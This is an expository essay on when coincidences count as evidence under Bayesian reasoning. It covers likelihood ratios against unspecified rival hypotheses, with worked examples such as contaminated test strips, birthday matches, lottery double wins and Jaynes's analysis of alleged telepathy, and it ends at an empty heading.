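# Coincidence as evidence when the rival explanations are unspecified

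## How a likelihood ratio works and what it leaves out

In the theory of evidence, a coincidence is a match or pattern that is improbable by chance and would be more probable under some other explanation. For example, two students give the same six wrong answers on an exam, or an AI system behaves well in all of a thousand tests. People who argue from a coincidence tend to reason that it would almost certainly not have happened if their favoured hypothesis were false, and that since it did happen, the hypothesis is very probably true.

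This argument depends on the probability of the coincidence if the hypothesis is false, which is harder to determine than it looks. A hypothesis can be false in many ways, and some of them, perhaps ones nobody has listed, might easily produce the same coincidence. Philosophers and statisticians have argued about this difficulty since at least the 1960s, mostly in terms of Bayesian reasoning, which represents degrees of belief as probabilities and has a rule for updating them on new evidence.

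### Prior, likelihood and posterior

H stands for a hypothesis and E for a piece of evidence. The prior, P(H), is the probability of H before anyone takes E into account. The posterior, P(H|E), is its probability afterwards (the bar means "given"). The likelihood, P(E|H), is the probability of E if H is true. The term is easily mistaken for the probability of H, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) calls it an unfortunate choice that statisticians are now stuck with. The same entry gives an example of how much P(E|H) and P(H|E) can differ: about 57% of the Americans who died in 2000 were 75 or older, but about 8% of Americans in that age group died that year.

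Bayes' theorem connects the two directions. By definition P(H|E) is P(H and E) divided by P(E), and P(H and E) is the same thing as P(E|H) × P(H). So:

P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E)

The awkward term is P(E), the overall probability of the evidence, because it depends on every hypothesis that might be true. There is a way to make it disappear. Write the same equation for not-H, divide one equation by the other, and P(E) cancels:

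P(H|E) / P(not-H|E) = [P(E|H) / P(E|not-H)] × [P(H) / P(not-H)]

In the odds form of Bayes' theorem, the posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Odds are a probability divided by the probability of the opposite. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another.

An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes a blood test for HIV that is positive for 99% of infected patients and 5% of uninfected ones. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is 0.99/0.05, or about 20. If a patient comes from a group in which one person in ten has the virus, the prior odds of infection are 1 to 9, and a positive result raises them to 2.2 to 1, a probability of 69%. If one person in a thousand in the group has it, the same result gives a probability of 2%. The evidence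 is equally strong in both cases, but the prior odds are different.

Cancelling P(E) does not remove the difficulty, because the ratio still contains P(E|not-H). In the HIV case this is easy to estimate, because a laboratory can test many uninfected people and count the positives. Each cause of a false positive shows up in the count about as often as it occurs among the people tested, so nobody has to know what the causes are. Most hypotheses have no such population to test. Titelbaum's textbook chapter *The Problem of the Priors and Alternatives to Bayesianism* (2022) gives general relativity as an example. The theory makes predictions about experiments, but it is unclear what to expect from an experiment if one supposes only that the theory is false.

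### Two ratios with one name

The phrase "likelihood ratio" covers two quantities, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines both. One compares H with not-H, as in the odds form above. The other compares H with a single named hypothesis, H*:

P(E|H) / P(E|H*)

Similarly, this pairwise ratio multiplies the odds of H against H*, but it doesn't determine how probable either one is.

A card example from the statistician Richard Royall, which Titelbaum discusses, shows how much the difference matters. Someone shuffles a deck and draws the ace of diamonds. An ordinary deck gives that draw a probability of 1/52, and a trick deck containing only aces of diamonds gives it a probability of 1. The pairwise ratio therefore favors the trick deck 52 to 1, but it compares only those two decks. The same draw decisively favors the ordinary deck over a trick deck of kings of diamonds. Many readers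 have found the 52 to 1 ratio absurd because some trick deck would match whatever card came up, but the absurdity goes away when the ratio is read as a comparison between two particular decks.

Now compare the ordinary deck with its negation. The likelihood ratio then depends on which other decks are possible. Suppose the only others are the fifty-two trick decks made of a single repeated card, all equally probable. One of them gives the draw a probability of 1 and the other fifty-one give it 0, so the average over "not an ordinary deck" is 1/52, the same as for the ordinary deck. The ratio is 1, and the draw is no evidence about whether the deck is ordinary. It only rules out fifty-one of the trick decks and makes the remaining one more probable. But if the only alternative is a trick deck the dealer owns, all aces of diamonds, the same draw gives a ratio of 52 to 1 against an ordinary deck.

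The general formula takes two steps. Let A stand for each rival in turn, where a rival is any other hypothesis that could account for the evidence, and divide the rivals up so that no two can be true together and one of them must be true if H is false. (Hypotheses that give E no chance at all can go on the list as well, since they add nothing to the total except their share of the weight.) If E happens and H is false, then E happens together with one of the A's, so P(E and not-H) is the sum of P(E|A) × P(A) over all of them. Dividing by P(not-H) turns each P(A) into P(A|not-H), the probability of A supposing that H is false:

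P(E|not-H) = the sum, over every A, of P(E|A) × P(A|not-H)

So the likelihood of not-H is a weighted average. A hypothesis made up of several more specific ones is called composite, and its likelihood depends on how probable each part is as well as on what each part predicts. An average lies between the smallest and largest values being averaged. The older *Inductive Logic* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about P(E), which is the same sort of average, and adds that its exact value can't be calculated while some of the alternatives remain unspecified. The limits help little when they are far apart. A rival with a weight of one in a thousand that predicts E with certainty adds 0.001 to the sum. If every other rival gives E a probability of one in ten billion, the first rival accounts for almost all of P(E|not-H).

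The common defence of likelihood ratios, that they are the objective part of the calculation and only the priors are open to dispute, is fair enough for a ratio between two exact hypotheses but fails for the ratio between H and not-H. Two people who disagree about how honest the dealer is will still agree on 1/52 and 1. But the ratio between H and not-H depends on the weights P(A|not-H), which come from the priors of the rivals. Anyone who says that a coincidence had one chance in a million if H is false has already assumed, perhaps without noticing, which rivals exist and how probable each one is.

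### Five infected dishes

*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) uses an example of a restaurant inspection to introduce a formal theory of how to take up new hypotheses. A food safety inspector wants to know whether a restaurant takes the legal precautions against food poisoning. She anonymously orders five dishes and tests each one with a strip that detects a harmful strain of *Salmonella*. She assumes that the strips work perfectly, and that each dish has a 1% chance of infection in a careful kitchen and a 20% chance in a careless one. All five strips come out positive.

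If the dishes are independent, the probability of five positives is 0.01 to the fifth power, or one in ten billion, for a careful kitchen and 0.2 to the fifth power, or 0.00032, for a careless one. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3.2 million to one in favor of carelessness. An inspector who began undecided between the two would now put the probability of a careful kitchen at about three in ten million, and she would probably see no need for more evidence before writing her report.

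She then realizes that the strips themselves might be contaminated, in which case every dish would test positive whatever was in it. Under this hypothesis, the five positives have a probability of 1. Wenmackers and Romeijn suppose that she initially finds all three hypotheses equally probable. If so, contaminated strips are 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen after the five positives.

Equal priors overstate the chance that the strips are contaminated, since most testing strips are presumably fine. Suppose instead, for illustration, that the priors are 0.699 for a careful kitchen, 0.3 for a careless one, and 0.001 for contaminated strips. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives about 0.00000000007 for the careful kitchen, 0.000096 for the careless kitchen, and 0.001 for the strips. Dividing each product by the sum of the three gives posteriors of about 91% for contaminated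 strips, 9% for a careless kitchen, and almost zero for a careful one.

It is worth following the calculation one dish at a time.

| Positive results so far | Careful kitchen | Careless kitchen | Contaminated strips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.9% | 30% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 10.3% | 88.2% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 91.8% | 7.7% |
| 3 | 0.02% | 70.6% | 29.4% |
| 4 | under 0.001% | 32.4% | 67.6% |
| 5 | under 0.00001% | 8.8% | 91.2% |

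As the inspector would expect, the first two positives raise the probability that the kitchen is careless, to 92%. From the third dish on, each positive lowers it, because only carelessness and contaminated strips are still plausible, and a positive is five times as probable with contaminated strips as in a careless kitchen. The likelihood ratio of careless to careful still grows by a factor of twenty per dish, reaching 3.2 million. That figure is correct, but it compares carelessness with a hypothesis that is no longer plausible.

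The five positives favour carelessness over a careful kitchen by millions to one, but they are evidence against carelessness when it is compared with its negation. With these priors, "not careless" consists of a careful kitchen, with a weight of 0.699/0.7, and faulty strips, with a weight of 0.001/0.7. The average likelihood under "not careless" is about 0.0014, nearly all of it from faulty strips. Dividing the likelihood under carelessness, 0.00032, by this average gives a ratio of roughly 0.22, which lowers the probability of carelessness from 30% to 9%.

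The 91% depends on the prior for the strips, which is invented, and on the 20% infection rate for a careless kitchen. With a prior of about one in ten thousand, the strips and the careless kitchen would be equally probable, and with a prior of one in a million, the probability of the strips would be only 1%. The 20% is uncertain too, because "careless" is plausibly a composite hypothesis, since some careless kitchens are worse than others. Suppose that half of them infect 10% of their dishes and half infect 30%. The average rate is still 20%, but the probability of five positives in a row rises to 0.00122, because the worst kitchens produce such runs far more often, and the probability of the strips drops from 91% to 73%. A single figure for a rival explanation can therefore conceal an average over different cases, as the figure for not-H does.

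The verdict against the careful kitchen still holds. Its posterior was about seven in ten million when there were only two hypotheses, with the same 7 to 3 odds between them, and it is lower still with the strips added. This is an instance of a general result. The current edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* shows that the posterior of a hypothesis, calculated on the assumption that the truth is on a given list, is an upper bound on its posterior without that assumption. Comparing the listed hypotheses can therefore show that one of them is improbable, and adding more hypotheses will not change that. The comparison cannot establish the winner in the same way, because an unlisted hypothesis might account for the evidence better.

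The inspector also slightly changes what she counts as her evidence, as Wenmackers and Romeijn point out in a footnote. At first she would have described it as "five dishes out of five are infected", which assumes that the strips are perfect. Contaminated strips would not explain that. Once she doubts the strips, she can say only that "five dishes out of five appear to be infected", which the new hypothesis explains perfectly.

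The physicist Jaynes gives a parallel case in the section *Multiple hypothesis testing* of *Probability Theory*. An imaginary robot inspects widgets from a box in which, on one hypothesis, a third are defective, and on another, a sixth. Jaynes then adds a third hypothesis, with a prior of about one in a million, that something went badly wrong with the machine and 99% of the widgets are defective. Each defective widget nearly triples the odds of the broken machine against the one-third box, so thirteen in a row (from a large box) are enough to overcome prior odds of a million to one. The robot can reach this conclusion only because Jaynes included the broken machine in its list of hypotheses. A hypothesis missing from the list has, in effect, a prior of zero, which no run of defective widgets can raise.

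The inspector happened to think of the third hypothesis after the fifth dish. If she hadn't, the same five strips would have given her a posterior for carelessness within a millionth of certainty, with no error in her arithmetic. The statistician G. A. Barnard raised the general problem with Leonard Savage, a leading Bayesian, in a 1962 exchange that *G.A. Barnard* (2017) reprints. Barnard said that probabilities add up to one only if they cover all the possibilities, so anyone who assigns them to hypotheses should be able to list every hypothesis that might explain the data. Hardly anyone can do this. The list can include "none of the above", which philosophers call the catch-all, but calculating P(E|not-H) then requires a likelihood for it, and it is far from obvious what that should be. What, then, should the inspector conclude from five positive strips if she hasn't thought of the third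 hypothesis?

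## When a coincidence is evidence and when it is only improbable

The inspector could try to judge the kitchen without considering rival explanations. If the kitchen is careful, the probability of five positives out of five is one in ten billion. She might reason that events so improbable don't happen, so the kitchen isn't careful, and leave the true explanation open. If this kind of argument worked, nobody would need a list of hypotheses or a likelihood for the catch-all.

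Coin tosses show why an event's low probability is not enough to make it evidence against chance. Twenty tosses of a fair coin can produce 2 to the twentieth power, or 1,048,576, different sequences, each with the same probability of slightly less than one in a million. Whatever sequence comes up was therefore almost certain not to. If that were a reason to think the coin unfair, we would have reason to think every fair coin unfair.

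Most people would be suspicious of twenty heads in a row but not of a particular jumble of twenty heads and tails, although a fair coin is equally likely to produce either sequence. The difference in suspicion must come from something other than the probability of each sequence by chance.

### Probabilistic modus tollens

Modus tollens is the deductive rule that if a hypothesis rules out an event, and the event happens, then the hypothesis is false. The inspector's shortcut is a probabilistic version of this rule: H makes E very improbable, E happened, so H is probably false. In *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning*, the philosopher Elliott Sober argues that the probabilistic version is invalid. In one of his counterexamples, a roulette wheel has a 1/38 probability of landing on double-zero, and it does so 100 times in 3,800 spins, exactly as often as expected. The probability of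 that exact sequence of results is less than one in 10 to the 200th power, but nobody would reject the 1/38 for that reason.

Sober also gives a general reason. A theory that makes many independent predictions, each probable but none certain, gives a very low probability to all of them coming true. If it gives each of a thousand such events a probability of 99%, the probability that all thousand occur is about one in 23,000.

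People on both sides of the dispute over evolution make this mistake. Michael Behe, a proponent of intelligent design, argues that natural selection is very unlikely to produce certain complex biochemical systems, and concludes that an intelligent agent designed them. Sober objects that Behe never says how probable the details of those systems would be if someone had designed them. Sober also criticizes the biologist Richard Dawkins, who proposed rejecting any theory of the origin of life that gives life on Earth a probability below one in 100 billion billion.

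A weaker version of the argument holds that an improbable event counts at least somewhat against the hypothesis that makes it improbable. Sober answers it with another of Royall's examples. A man has two urns, one in which 2% of the balls are white and another in which 0.0001% are. His valet brings him one of the urns, and he draws a white ball. The draw was improbable if he has the 2% urn, but 20,000 times less probable if he has the other. It is therefore strong evidence that he has the 2% urn, even though that hypothesis made the draw improbable.

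In place of probabilistic modus tollens, Sober puts the Law of Likelihood. Evidence E favors one hypothesis over another if and only if the first gives E a higher probability. How low the two probabilities are makes no difference. As with Royall's cards, the verdict depends on the comparison: a long run of mostly tails favors a fair coin over one biased towards heads, but it favors a coin biased towards tails over a fair one. The statistician R. A. Fisher, who developed significance testing, wrote that after a very improbable result either a rare chance has occurred or the theory is false. Sober accepts this, but he denies that it amounts to evidence against the theory. (If a theory rules E out completely, E does refute it, with no need for a comparison.)

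Bayesians also take the priors into account. On either approach, five positive strips count against the hypothesis that the kitchen is careful only because the rival explanations make that result far more probable. If every rival had made it less probable, the five strips would have been evidence that the kitchen was careful.

### Surprise and the definition of a coincidence

Laplace, one of the founders of Bayesian statistics, gave an early account of why some improbable events need explaining. Suppose that letters on a table spell "Constantinople". Chance is as likely to produce this arrangement as any other. But the word is in use, so it is far more likely that a person arranged the letters than that they fell that way by chance.

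Griffiths (2004), in the psychology dissertation *Causes, Coincidences, and Theories*, quotes this passage and notes that the philosopher Paul Horwich had published an account much like his own in 1982. The statistician I. J. Good held a similar view. In a review of Horwich's book, he wrote that people tend to be surprised when an observation is much more probable under some other hypothesis that is "not entirely untenable". On this sort of account, an improbable event is surprising if it casts doubt on the assumptions that made it improbable. The other hypothesis must be worth taking seriously, because some hypothesis can always make an event probable.

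Suppose the alternative to a fair coin in the twenty tosses is a biased coin whose probability of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Under this alternative, every number of heads from 0 to 20 has probability 1/21. Only one sequence has twenty heads, so its probability is 1/21. There are 184,756 equally probable sequences with ten heads, so each has about one chance in 3.9 million. With a fair coin, every sequence has one chance in 1.05 million. Twenty heads therefore favor the biased coin by about 50,000 to 1, while any particular sequence with ten heads favors the fair coin by almost 4 to 1.

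Griffiths shows that belonging to a rare kind of sequence doesn't explain why twenty heads seem remarkable either. Four heads in four tosses have a probability of 6.25%. Fifteen heads in twenty-three tosses are rarer, at 5.84%, but nobody finds them remarkable. The ratio does distinguish the two results. Four heads favor a biased coin by 3.2 to 1, while any sequence of fifteen heads and eight tails slightly favors a fair one. This is because a biased coin's probability is spread over only five possible numbers of heads in four tosses, but over twenty-four in twenty-three tosses.

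*Randomness and Coincidences* (Griffiths and Tenenbaum, 2001) measures the size of a coincidence by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between a regular process and a random one. *From mere coincidences to meaningful discoveries* (Griffiths and Tenenbaum, 2007) adds the prior. It defines a coincidence as an event that supports an alternative to the currently favored causal theory, but not necessarily by enough to overcome the alternative's low prior. This definition is narrower than one that counts every improbable match as a coincidence. Once the support is strong enough to make the alternative acceptable, the event counts as evidence rather than a coincidence.

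Griffiths illustrates the point with two tests. In one, a drug that might affect the sex of rats is followed by eight male births in a row. In the other, a friend who claims to have psychic powers concentrates on a coin that then lands heads eight times in a row. The likelihood ratio in favor of an effect is about 28 to 1 in both. Most people would begin to believe that the drug works but attribute the heads to coincidence.

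### The experiments

To test the definition, Griffiths gave 101 Stanford undergraduates the same eight results, each out of 100 trials: 47, 51, 55, 59, 63, 70, 87 and 99. Some students read that these were the numbers of heads when coins were tossed in front of people who claimed psychokinetic powers. Others read that they were the numbers of male rats born to mothers given drugs meant to affect the sex of their young. For each story, one group rated from 1 to 10 how likely the effect was to be real, and another group marked each result as "just a coincidence" or "compelling evidence".

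In both stories, fewer students chose "coincidence" as the numbers rose, but the change came at lower numbers for the rats. Students responded to 87 heads about as they did to 63 males, and to 99 heads about as they did to 70 males. The more likely one group thought an effect was, the fewer people in the other group called the result a coincidence, with a correlation of −0.98.

Griffiths then estimated each student's prior from their choices. Among those who chose between coincidence and evidence, the median prior was 0.0004 for psychokinesis and 0.23 for the drugs. With these priors, eight in a row would give psychokinesis a probability of about 1% and the drug about 89%. The model's good fit is not very strong support by itself, because Griffiths estimated the priors from the same answers the model had to reproduce. The correlation is better evidence because it connects the answers of separate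 groups.

Two further experiments tested whether people's judgments of how big a coincidence is follow the likelihood ratio. In the first, 93 students imagined meeting groups of people and rated how big a coincidence each of fourteen sets of birthdays would be. Griffiths compared the ratings with a model in which the alternative to chance was that some of the people were there because of their birthdays. The model averaged over 11,358 possible rules for choosing them, such as a single date, a pair of neighboring days or a calendar month. Its ranking of the sets agreed closely with the students' (a rank correlation of 0.92, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Students rated four birthdays on August 3 a bigger coincidence than four on the 17th of different months, which they rated bigger than four in January. A narrow rule concentrates its probability on fewer dates, so birthdays that match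 it give more support to the alternative. When Griffiths removed this feature from the model, the correlation fell to 0.12.

In the other experiment, 235 students read that bombs were equally likely to fall anywhere in London, then rated how big a coincidence the pattern of bomb sites was on each of twelve maps. The alternative was that some of the bombs had a common target, and the ratings had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the likelihood ratio. The number of bombs, the tightness of the cluster and the share of bombs inside it all affected the ratings as the model predicted.

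Griffiths concludes that people judge the strength of evidence well and go wrong over coincidences mainly by giving strange hypotheses too high a prior. The experiments support the first claim for patterns that a researcher has already picked out. The students did not have to find the patterns themselves or consider how many others they might have noticed.

Johansen and Osman (2020), in *Coincidence Judgment in Causal Reasoning*, instead used real coincidences from a diary study. In four experiments, a measure of coincidence strength based on Griffiths and Tenenbaum's theory was an important predictor of how coincidental people found an event, but it did not fully explain those judgments. Their own definition adds the search for a cause. They define a coincidence as a surprising repetition of a pattern that seems unlikely by chance, but which people ascribe to chance anyway because they have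 found no more plausible mechanism. For example, someone might think of an old friend shortly before the friend calls. The call would be more probable if telepathy existed, so it supports telepathy a little, but most people's prior for telepathy is far too low for this to matter.

### The pump and the bombs

Griffiths and Tenenbaum open their 2007 paper with two clusters on the map of London. A violent outbreak of cholera that began in late August 1854 killed more than 500 people in a fortnight, most of them in a small part of Soho. The physician John Snow already doubted the common view that bad air spread the disease. He suspected a water pump on Broad Street, though he found little evidence of contamination. When he collected the locations of the cases, he found that they clustered tightly around the pump. After the pump handle was removed, the disease spread no further, and Snow used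 the episode to argue that infected water causes cholera.

Towards the end of the Second World War, many Londoners believed that German flying bombs were landing in clusters, with more of them on the poorer parts of the city. After the war R. D. Clarke, who worked for an insurance company, examined 144 square miles of south London where 537 bombs had fallen. He divided the area into small squares and counted the bombs in each. The counts followed the Poisson distribution, as expected if the bombs had fallen at random, each landing independently of the others and equally likely to hit any square.

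Griffiths thinks the two cases differ mainly in the opportunity for further testing. Snow's hypothesis led to other investigations, while Londoners under attack had no good way of checking theirs. That is plausible, but Clarke's counts suggest that Londoners also misread the evidence. Bombs scattered at random will leave some squares empty and hit others several times, so we should expect some clusters. Someone who finds the worst-hit patch on the map and then asks how probable it was that so many bombs would fall there has chosen the patch because of where the bombs fell. Snow, by contrast, suspected the Broad Street pump before he mapped the cases.

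### Describing the match after seeing it

The four August birthdays show how large this effect can be. The probability that four randomly chosen people were all born on August 3 is one in 17.7 billion, ignoring leap years. If the host of the party invited only people born on August 3, the match is certain. The likelihood ratio for this hypothesis over chance therefore seems to be 17.7 billion to 1.

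But nobody would have thought of August 3 before hearing the birthdays. Someone might have thought that the host chose people who share a birthday, whatever the date. This composite hypothesis consists of 365 specific ones, only one of which predicts four birthdays on August 3. If all the dates are equally probable, the composite hypothesis has a likelihood of 1/365, and the ratio falls to 48.6 million to 1. Describing the evidence as "all on the same day" gives the same ratio, since the probability of that by chance is one in 48.6 million. A guest would also have noticed birthdays on neighboring days or on the same day of different months. If the host applied a single rule to everyone, and we use Griffiths's list of rules and weights, the ratio drops to about 26 million to 1.

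The inflation comes from replacing an average with its largest term. Someone who sees the data first can pick the version of the hypothesis that fits best and give it the prior of the whole family. For the birthdays, the ratio is still enormous after dividing by several hundred to correct for this, but with a weaker match the same correction can leave no evidence.

People are good at finding explanations that fit the data. In Griffiths's birthday experiment, students rated longer lists of unrelated dates higher, contrary to the model. He asked 73 other students to explain their ratings. Most saw no pattern in these lists, but 23 pointed out that the dates were suspiciously evenly spread over the year.

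*Methods for Studying Coincidences* (Diaconis and Mosteller, 1989) traces most remarkable coincidences to four sources. Some have a hidden cause, and some seem striking because of how memory and perception work. Others come from what Diaconis and Mosteller call multiple endpoints, meaning that many different outcomes would have seemed equally striking and people count close matches as exact. The fourth source is the law of truly large numbers, under which almost any outrageous thing is likely to happen in a large enough sample. If something happens to one person in a million each day, it should happen 250 times a day in a country of 250 million people, or close to 100,000 times a year.

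Counting close matches as well as exact ones makes a coincidence more likely, as a variant of the birthday problem shows. In a room of 23 people, there is about an even chance that two of them share a birthday. The chance is that high because 23 people form 253 pairs, and it surprises many people because they think only of one person's chances of a match. If birthdays a day apart also count, 14 people are enough for about an even chance, and if birthdays up to a week apart count, 7 are enough.

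The NESS (2022), a sceptics' website, discusses reports of the same numbers coming up twice in a lottery. Two draws a day make 14 in a week, and comparing each draw with every other gives 91 chances of a repeat, many more than if only consecutive draws counted. Some matches are so odd that nobody would have thought to list them beforehand. Scientific American describes a woman who picked the winning numbers for both the Massachusetts and Rhode Island lotteries, but put each set on the other state's ticket.

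The best-known case is a woman who won the New Jersey lottery twice in four months. The New York Times reported the odds on its front page as 1 in 17 trillion. According to Diaconis and Mosteller, that is the correct chance that a particular person who buys one ticket in each of two lotteries will win both, but it has little relevance. The chance that somebody in the United States would win twice within a four-month period was better than 1 in 30, and over seven years it was better than even.

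These figures limit how strongly the double win can support the claim that American lotteries are corrupt. Even if corruption guaranteed a double winner somewhere in those four months, the likelihood ratio would be less than 30 to 1, because no likelihood can be higher than 1. Over seven years it would be less than 2 to 1. The 17 trillion figure would be relevant only if there had been a reason to single out this woman beforehand, for instance if her brother ran the machine. Without such a reason, a corrupt lottery was no more likely to favor her than any other player, so her identity doesn't change the ratio.

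Lotteries and birthdays are easy cases because we can count the tickets and the dates. For most coincidences, nobody knows how many other matches would have seemed equally striking. Johansen and Osman discuss the sun and the moon, which appear almost the same size from Earth, making total eclipses possible. Some religious believers see design in this. Sceptics tend to reply that Earth has many attributes, any of which might have produced a surprising match. The reply is reasonable, but there is no list of those attributes, so we can't use it to calculate how likely a surprising match was.

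New data can test a match that was noticed after the fact, if someone describes the expected match before the data come in. Edmond Halley noticed in a table of orbits that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 had followed similar paths, about 76 years apart. He had found this pattern after the fact, among many that such a table might contain. But he concluded that the three were a single comet and predicted that it would return around the end of 1758. It appeared that December, and because he had predicted the return, this match needs no allowance for the other patterns he might have noticed.

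### The sure-thing hypothesis

At the extreme, a hypothesis built after the fact predicts every detail of the data. Schiffels (2017), in *Hypothesis testing without Alternatives*, describes an example from Jaynes's *Probability Theory* called the "sure-thing hypothesis", which holds that only the observed data could have occurred. For twenty coin tosses, it gives the observed sequence a probability of 1, which is 1,048,576 times the probability under a fair coin. For a hundred tosses, the ratio is about 10 to the 30th power. By comparison, if a hundred tosses give 55 heads, the best hypothesis with a constant bias makes the observed sequence less than twice as probable as a fair coin does.

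The sure-thing hypothesis doesn't win, because its prior is tiny. Suppose that there is a 1% chance that something fixed all twenty tosses in advance, and a 99% chance that the coin is fair. There are 1,048,576 sequences that might have been fixed. If nothing favors one over another beforehand, each gets an equal share of the 1%, or about one in 100 million. After the tosses, the odds of the matching sure-thing hypothesis against the fair coin are:

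(0.01 / 1,048,576) × 1 to 0.99 × (1 / 1,048,576)

The large number appears on both sides and cancels, leaving odds of 1 to 99 that the tosses were fixed, the same as before anyone tossed the coin. As with the trick decks, the data show which sequence was fixed if one was, but are no evidence that one was.

Twenty heads in a row are different because a familiar object, a two-headed coin, would produce them. An explanation that predicts that sequence should therefore get far more than an equal share of the prior probability. If one coin in ten thousand has two heads and the rest are fair, the odds are about 105 to 1 that a coin that lands heads twenty times in a row has two heads.

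Schiffels would set the prior of a sure-thing hypothesis to zero. That avoids the problem but is too strict, because sometimes there is a good reason to single out one sequence. Suppose a magician hands over a sealed envelope before the first toss, and the paper inside lists all twenty results in order. By chance this would happen less than once in a million times, and nobody chose the description afterwards, so the match is very strong evidence against chance. But the match would be just as probable if the magician had switched the envelopes as if he had foreseen the tosses.

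## How one neglected rival limits what a coincidence can prove

If the magician's list covered two hundred tosses instead of twenty, chance would be a far less probable explanation, but the list would be no better evidence of foresight. A magician who can switch envelopes after twenty tosses can also switch them after two hundred, so the extra tosses don't help distinguish foresight from trickery. Jaynes analyzed a real case of this kind, in which researchers reported that a woman was telepathic.

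### Mrs Stewart's card guesses

Jaynes's *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of *Probability Theory*, takes its figures from a 1954 publication by Soal and Bateman. Gloria Stewart guessed cards, with a one-in-five chance of being right each time. In 37,100 guesses, chance alone would have given her about 7,420 correct answers. The report says she got 9,410, or 25.4%.

Her advantage was only five percentage points, but she kept it up over 37,100 trials. The standard deviation, which measures how far a score typically strays from its expected value, is the square root of 37,100 × 0.2 × 0.8, or about 77. Her score was 1,990 above the expected value, or 25.8 standard deviations.

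A low probability by chance is not enough, so Jaynes compares chance with the hypothesis that Mrs Stewart has a telepathic ability that makes her right 25.36% of the time. We can make the comparison one guess at a time. A correct guess has a probability of 0.2536 under telepathy and 0.2 under chance, so it multiplies the odds of telepathy by 1.268. A wrong guess has a probability of 0.7464 under telepathy and 0.8 under chance, so it multiplies them by 0.933. She made 9,410 correct guesses and 27,690 wrong ones:

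1.268^9,410 × 0.933^27,690 ≈ 10^136

The likelihood ratio for telepathy over chance is therefore about 10^136. This is somewhat inflated, because the 25.36% rate comes from the data. If telepathy were equally likely to produce any success rate from 20% to 100%, the ratio would be about 140 times smaller, but still about 10^134.

If telepathy and chance were the only possibilities, the priors would hardly matter. Someone who gave telepathy one chance in ten billion beforehand would now favor it by 10^126 to 1. Jaynes points out that a researcher with no special doubts about extrasensory perception (ESP) would arrive at a posterior with more than a hundred nines after the decimal point, and he imagines this researcher's anger when other people still don't believe in ESP.

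### Deception as a rival

Jaynes sides with the doubters because the calculation includes only two of the ways such a report could come about. The experimenters may have made mistakes in their records. Mrs Stewart may have tricked them for fun with a little mirror they didn't notice. Someone may have left out the days when she did badly, or made up the whole experiment. Jaynes calls all of these "deception", even the honest mistakes, because intent doesn't matter for his purposes.

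Readers have to describe the evidence more carefully, as the inspector did once she doubted her strips. The evidence is a report of 9,410 correct guesses, and false records can easily explain such a report.

Let H be telepathy, C chance, and D each deception hypothesis in turn. Then:

P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / [P(E|H) × P(H) + P(E|C) × P(C) + the sum, over every D, of P(E|D) × P(D)]

For the posterior of telepathy to come near 1, the first term in the square brackets must be much larger than all the others together. The term for chance is negligible. Jaynes then supposes that each kind of deception could produce the report about as easily as real telepathy could. The likelihoods cancel, and the condition for believing in telepathy becomes:

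P(H) must be much greater than the sum of P(D) over every D

The score no longer appears in the condition. Jaynes thinks one could list perhaps a hundred deception hypotheses that are not too far-fetched. He considers each more probable beforehand than telepathy, so any one of them would break the condition.

It seems fair to suppose that deception predicts the report as well as telepathy does, since neither a cheat nor a telepath had any particular reason to reach 9,410. Deception and telepathy are both composite hypotheses that spread their probability over many scores, and it isn't obvious which gives more to this one.

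### The ceiling

The same reasoning applies to any hypothesis H with a rival D that predicts the evidence equally well. Call their shared likelihood L, and let R be the total contribution of all other hypotheses:

P(H|E) = L × P(H) / [L × P(H) + L × P(D) + R]

R cannot be negative, so leaving it out can only make the fraction larger. L then cancels:

P(H|E) ≤ P(H) / [P(H) + P(D)]

The right-hand side is the highest posterior that H can reach while D predicts the evidence as well as H does. It depends only on the two priors.

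Jaynes puts his prior for ESP at 10^-10, or one in ten billion, but gives no figure for deception. If the prior for deception is one in a thousand, the ceiling on the posterior probability of ESP is 10^-10 / (10^-10 + 10^-3), or about one in ten million. The ceiling would still be about one in ten thousand if deception had a prior of only one in a million.

The table follows the three hypotheses with these priors, assuming that Mrs Stewart's success rate was constant and that deception and telepathy both predict that rate.

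| Guesses | Ratio of telepathy to chance | Chance | Deception | Telepathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 500 | 69 | 93.6% | 6.4% | 1 in 155 million |
| 1,000 | 4,700 | 17.4% | 82.6% | 1 in 12 million |
| 2,000 | 22 million | 0.004% | over 99.99% | 1 in 10 million |
| 37,100 | 10^136 | under 10^-130 | over 99.99% | 1 in 10 million |

Within 2,000 guesses, chance is no longer a plausible explanation and telepathy is about as probable as it will get, so the other 35,100 guesses make almost no difference to it. Each further success still counts against chance, but it supports telepathy and deception equally, so the odds of telepathy against deception stay at one to ten million in every row. In the restaurant, contaminated strips predicted the positives better than a careless kitchen did, so carelessness became less probable. Deception predicts the successes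 only as well as telepathy does, so telepathy keeps the probability it gained as chance became less plausible, but gains nothing more.

We can also express the ceiling as a limit on the likelihood ratio between H and not-H. The likelihood of not-H is an average over all the rivals, and D contributes L × P(D|not-H) to it, so the ratio can't exceed 1 / P(D|not-H). Mrs Stewart's score favors telepathy over its negation by at most about 1,000 to 1, even though it favors telepathy over chance by 10^136 to 1.

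For this reason, Jaynes says sensational reports defeat their own purpose. If deception starts out more probable than ESP, then the less probable the data are by chance, the more strongly they lead us to believe in deception. His calculation treats the guesses as independent, which he admits is naive. After a few hundred trials with the same excess of correct guesses, anyone would suspect a systematic cause and expect the excess to continue. He thinks allowing for this would change the numbers but not the conclusion. He also cites later investigations of Soal's experiments that found other evidence for deception.

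### Laplace on witnesses to miracles

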